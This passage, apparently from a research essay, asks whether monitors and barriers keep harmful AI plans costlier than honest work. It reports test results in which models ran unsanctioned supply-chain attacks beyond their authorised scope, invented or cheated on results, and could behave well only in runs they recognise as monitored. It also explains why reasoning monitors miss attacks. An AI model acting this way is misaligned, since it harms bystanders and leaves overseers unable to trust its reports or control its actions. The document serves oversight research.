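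A more capable agent may have a better honest option, but it may also have more to gain from a harmful plan. In the threshold formula with effort included, (*B* + *L* + *c*) / (*G* + *L*), multiplying all four amounts by ten does not change the threshold. Higher stakes therefore make honest work more attractive only if the value of honest work or the loss from being caught grows faster than the gain from the harmful plan.

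The table starts with values of 60 for honest work, 100 each for the gain and the loss, and 20 for the effort of hiding. The harmful plan has twelve steps, each with a 2% risk. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Success needed | Actual chance of success | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 78.5% | Honest |
| Effort falls from 20 to 5 | 82.5% | 78.5% | Honest |
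| Risk per step falls to 1% | 82.5% | 88.6% | Harmful |
| Honest work rises to 80 | 92.5% | 88.6% | Honest |
| Gain from the harmful plan rises to 150 | 74% | 88.6% | Harmful |
| Monitor improves, so risk returns to 2% | 74% | 78.5% | Harmful |

The better plan changes three times, and each change could plausibly result from progress in AI. In the last row, the monitor has caught up with the agent, but the harmful plan is still better because its gain has grown more than the value of honest work.

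### Longer plans

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main metric for AI agents, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but METR considers its current tasks unreliable beyond that length.

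Nobody tries to stop the agent in these software tasks, so they measure its ability to finish a plan but not to hide one. They do help estimate how much harder a plan is to finish when it gets longer. In the savings example, the bank check raised the work of inventing savings from 4 hours to 44. The next table leaves out detection and uses the same chance of failure for every hour of work.

| 50% time horizon | Real savings (30 hours) | Invented savings, no bank check (4 hours) | Invented savings, with bank check (44 hours) |
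|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 27% | 84% | 15% |
| 64 hours | 72% | 96% | 62% |
| 256 hours | 92% | 99% | 89% |

With the bank check in place, the honest plan is nearly twice as likely to succeed as the false one at a horizon of 16 hours, but the two are almost equally likely to succeed at 256 hours. An added cost that consists only of extra work therefore shrinks as horizons grow, even if the number of extra hours stays the same.

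Without the bank check, a longer horizon mainly improves the honest plan's chance of success. An agent with a 16-hour horizon will probably fail to find real savings but can easily invent them. At 256 hours, both plans nearly always work, so the agent has much less reason to cheat. Many of the agents in the 2026 incidents were working on tasks that no model had solved honestly, and a more capable model might have solved some of them. Developers would lose this advantage if they kept giving each new model tasks that were too hard for it.

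### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges come closer to harmful plans because a model has to combine many steps into one attack on a simulated computer network. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that one model completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The range had no active defenders, and AISI wrote in July 2026 that its ranges also lacked defensive software and penalties for setting off alerts.

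More computing power made these attacks more successful. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. Cheaper tokens would therefore let an agent succeed more often even if the model didn't change.

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a hardened network with no deliberately planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The table combines figures from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

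| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The cost of a successful attack fell by about 60% from one Astra model to the next. If hiding the attack had doubled the number of tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra would have used another $168 of computing. The median fraud in ACFE's survey cost the victim $104,000, so the extra $168 would make few plans on that scale unattractive.

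Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team and nobody responded to alerts. A network fault also let the models start closer to their targets than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The range therefore shows that the effort an attack takes is falling quickly, but it can't show whether the risk of being caught has fallen.

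A separate comparison suggests that attacks may become easier for AI without evasion becoming easier too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol by an outside security company. The success rate on long attack scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra, while the rate on challenges that tested evasion only went from 51% to 52%. Astra's successful attacks on real software and hardware also used much less compute than Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

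Astra thus became a much better attacker without becoming noticeably better at evasion. This is the best available evidence that the risk of detection can hold steady while effort falls. But Irregular's suite had only 22 challenges across evasion and two other skills. If some of the evasion challenges were very easy and the rest very hard, both models would score about 50% even if one were somewhat better.

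### Whether monitors can keep up

The tests above held the defences fixed while the agents changed. In practice, developers also improve their monitors, and a new model can be a better monitor as well as a better agent. None of these tests measured agents and monitors improving together.

There are some signs that monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government and elsewhere about how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor during use and investigate after an incident.

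A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also fail because the model never discusses the harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated AISI's July incident in simulation with several models. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A monitor that looked only for such reasoning would have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks. Evading a monitor this way takes no skill at hiding, so a weaker agent can benefit as much as a stronger one.

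Monitors that check outside records depend less on the gap in ability between monitor and agent. An auditor who compares a claimed saving with the bank's own statement doesn't need to be cleverer than the agent. A more capable agent may find it easier to break into the bank, but its arguments can't change the balance on the statement.

### Models that recognise a test

Greater capability can also help an agent work out when someone is watching. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's recognition that it is being tested, and "simulation awareness" to mean its recognition that the systems it is dealing with aren't real.

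Suppose a company monitors half of its agents' runs and catches 80% of the harmful actions in them. An agent that can't tell which runs are monitored faces a 40% risk of detection. If it needs at least an 80% chance of success to choose the harmful plan, as in the original savings example, it works honestly every time. An agent that can tell works honestly in the monitored runs but chooses the harmful plan in the rest, where it faces no risk of detection, so the same monitor deters it only half the time.

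Järviniemi and colleagues measured both kinds of awareness in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models showed much higher awareness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for every other model.

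These numbers don't measure capability alone, since models also differ in how readily they write down their suspicions. The counts may also be too low. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers' tools sometimes missed Astra's statements about the simulation because its reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models.

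A model's awareness of being tested can bias the result in either direction. A model that suspects it is in an alignment test may behave better than it otherwise would, so it looks safer than it is. A model that believes its victims are simulated may attack more freely, so it looks more dangerous than it is. In both cases, the model is responding to a different risk or harm than it would in real use, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of a real barrier.

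### Comparing one generation with the next

In AISI's simulated challenges, newer OpenAI models more often tried supply-chain attacks on programmers who had nothing to do with the exercise. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that the target uses. The models had to break into a specified target, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. GPT-6 Astra tried these attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which it thinks would have blocked much of this behaviour.

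By contrast, when Anthropic reran its own incidents, newer models acted harmfully less often than Mythos 5, in about 30% of runs compared with about 80%. Anthropic's later models also made fewer attacks in AISI's second round of simulated challenges, which tested eight models. Järviniemi and colleagues examined what the models wrote when they stopped short of attacking.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
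|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had an attack rate of zero. Opus 5.5 mostly judged the attack to be out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into obstacles or expected to. Barriers apparently stopped or deterred GPT-5.5, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might get past them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to Sol and Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. They treat the reasons as only indicative, because many transcripts contained a mixture of them.

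Souly and colleagues found that Astra's attempts often ended while it was creating a false identity, because it kept failing a test meant to keep out bots or couldn't get a disposable email address. Some runs reached their limit of 200 turns at this stage, so the success rates might have been higher with more turns. These checks burden a dishonest agent more than an honest one that doesn't need a new identity. However, more persistence or better image recognition can overcome barriers of this kind.

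Even the size of the gap between Astra and Sol depends on the test. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. In another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

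Some of the disagreement may come from how clearly the instructions stated the limits. AISI's standard instructions listed the networks that were in scope. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks, Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Astra's attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The added sentence did not change how much effort an attack took or how likely it was to be detected. A model can therefore look safe in a test that states the limits and dangerous in one where it has to infer them.

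An attack rate depends on both willingness and ability. Suppose 40% of runs contain an agent willing to attack, and 16% of those agents deliver the code. The attack rate is then 6.4%, close to Sol's. If the next model is just as willing but delivers the code in 73% of its attempts, the rate rises to 29.2%, the same as Astra's. Roughly the same rise could occur if both models succeeded in 73% of attempts and the share of runs with a willing agent grew from 9% to 40%. Better barriers would help in the first case, while the second would call for better training.

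Neither explanation shows how large the added cost is, because nobody measured what an honest plan for the same goal would have taken. A model may attack more often because attacks have become easier, because honest solutions are still out of reach, or because it doesn't consider the people it attacks to be real. The lower attack rates of Anthropic's models are also hard to interpret, because Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from models noticing that they are being tested.

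### The case for each outcome

The added cost may shrink as AI becomes more capable because harmful plans would take less effort. A successful attack on Zero Energy took about 60% less effort between two closely related models. As models become able to complete longer tasks, the extra hours a plan takes also matter less. Stronger models can overcome practical barriers that often stopped weaker ones. A more capable agent may also recognise which runs are monitored, in which case even a good monitor would deter it only some of the time.

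This case is convincing for barriers that only add work. It is weaker for the risk of detection, because none of the successful attacks on AISI's ranges had to get past a security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that models on the earlier range faced "no penalties" for actions that would trigger alerts. An agent that had to avoid alerts might work more slowly or give up some routes, and the $168 doesn't account for either.

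Barriers may continue to make harmful plans less worthwhile as AI becomes more capable, because some of them, such as records held by someone else, don't depend on outthinking the agent. Irregular's results on evasion were flat, which also suggests that hiding doesn't automatically get easier when attacking does. If developers share the gains from honest work with capable agents, or at least set them tasks they can complete, the agents have more to lose by cheating.

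Experiments on lying give this side limited support. Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning made models more honest, but they also cite research suggesting that the tendency to deceive grows with a model's size and the computing power it uses to answer. The dilemmas in which reasoning turned deceptive answers into honest ones also differed largely between models, with an average overlap of only 17%, so a developer can't assume that a lie that was hard for one model to sustain will be hard for the next.

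Effort will probably stop being much of an obstacle for capable agents, except where a plan needs money, another person's help or control of someone else's records. The evidence doesn't support a similar forecast about detection, because detection depends on how much developers invest in monitors, and nobody has published a series of tests in which agents and monitors improved side by side.

### A test that would separate them

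Researchers could measure the added effort and risk directly with the paired test suggested earlier, in which one copy of a model finds real savings and another falsifies them. The added effort would be the difference between the copies in tokens, hours and money. The added risk would be the share of false savings that the overseers caught minus the share of real savings they wrongly rejected.

The researchers would then repeat the test with several generations of models and two monitors. One would stay the same throughout, and the other would use a model from the same generation as the agent. If detection fell with the fixed monitor but held steady with the improving one, developers could preserve the added cost by upgrading their monitors. If it fell with both, the added cost would be shrinking despite the upgrades. If it held steady even with the fixed monitor, the barrier would probably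 depend on something other than cleverness, as the bank statement does.

Such a test would be affordable. Researchers would need about 430 runs per generation to detect a fall in the detection rate from 10% to 5% with reasonable confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price the test would cost about $72,000 for each generation and monitor.

Telling a copy to cheat can't show whether it would choose to, so a second experiment would let the agent choose and vary the reward for honest work. Suppose an agent without a monitor switches to the honest plan once the reward for honest work exceeds 40, and an agent with a monitor switches once it exceeds 15. The monitor has lowered the value of the harmful plan by 25 relative to the honest one. If that reduction were only 10 for the next generation, the monitor's effect would have shrunk. A third group would receive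 a plain prohibition and no monitor, since the coffee traders stopped their inflated sales under either a prohibition or a monitor.

The results would still depend on whether the models believed in the rewards and the monitor. Asking them isn't enough, because most of the models in the recreated AISI incident frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers would also have to check whether the copies assigned to honest work cheated. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a copy that cheats on the honest task would make the harmful plan's added cost look smaller than it is.
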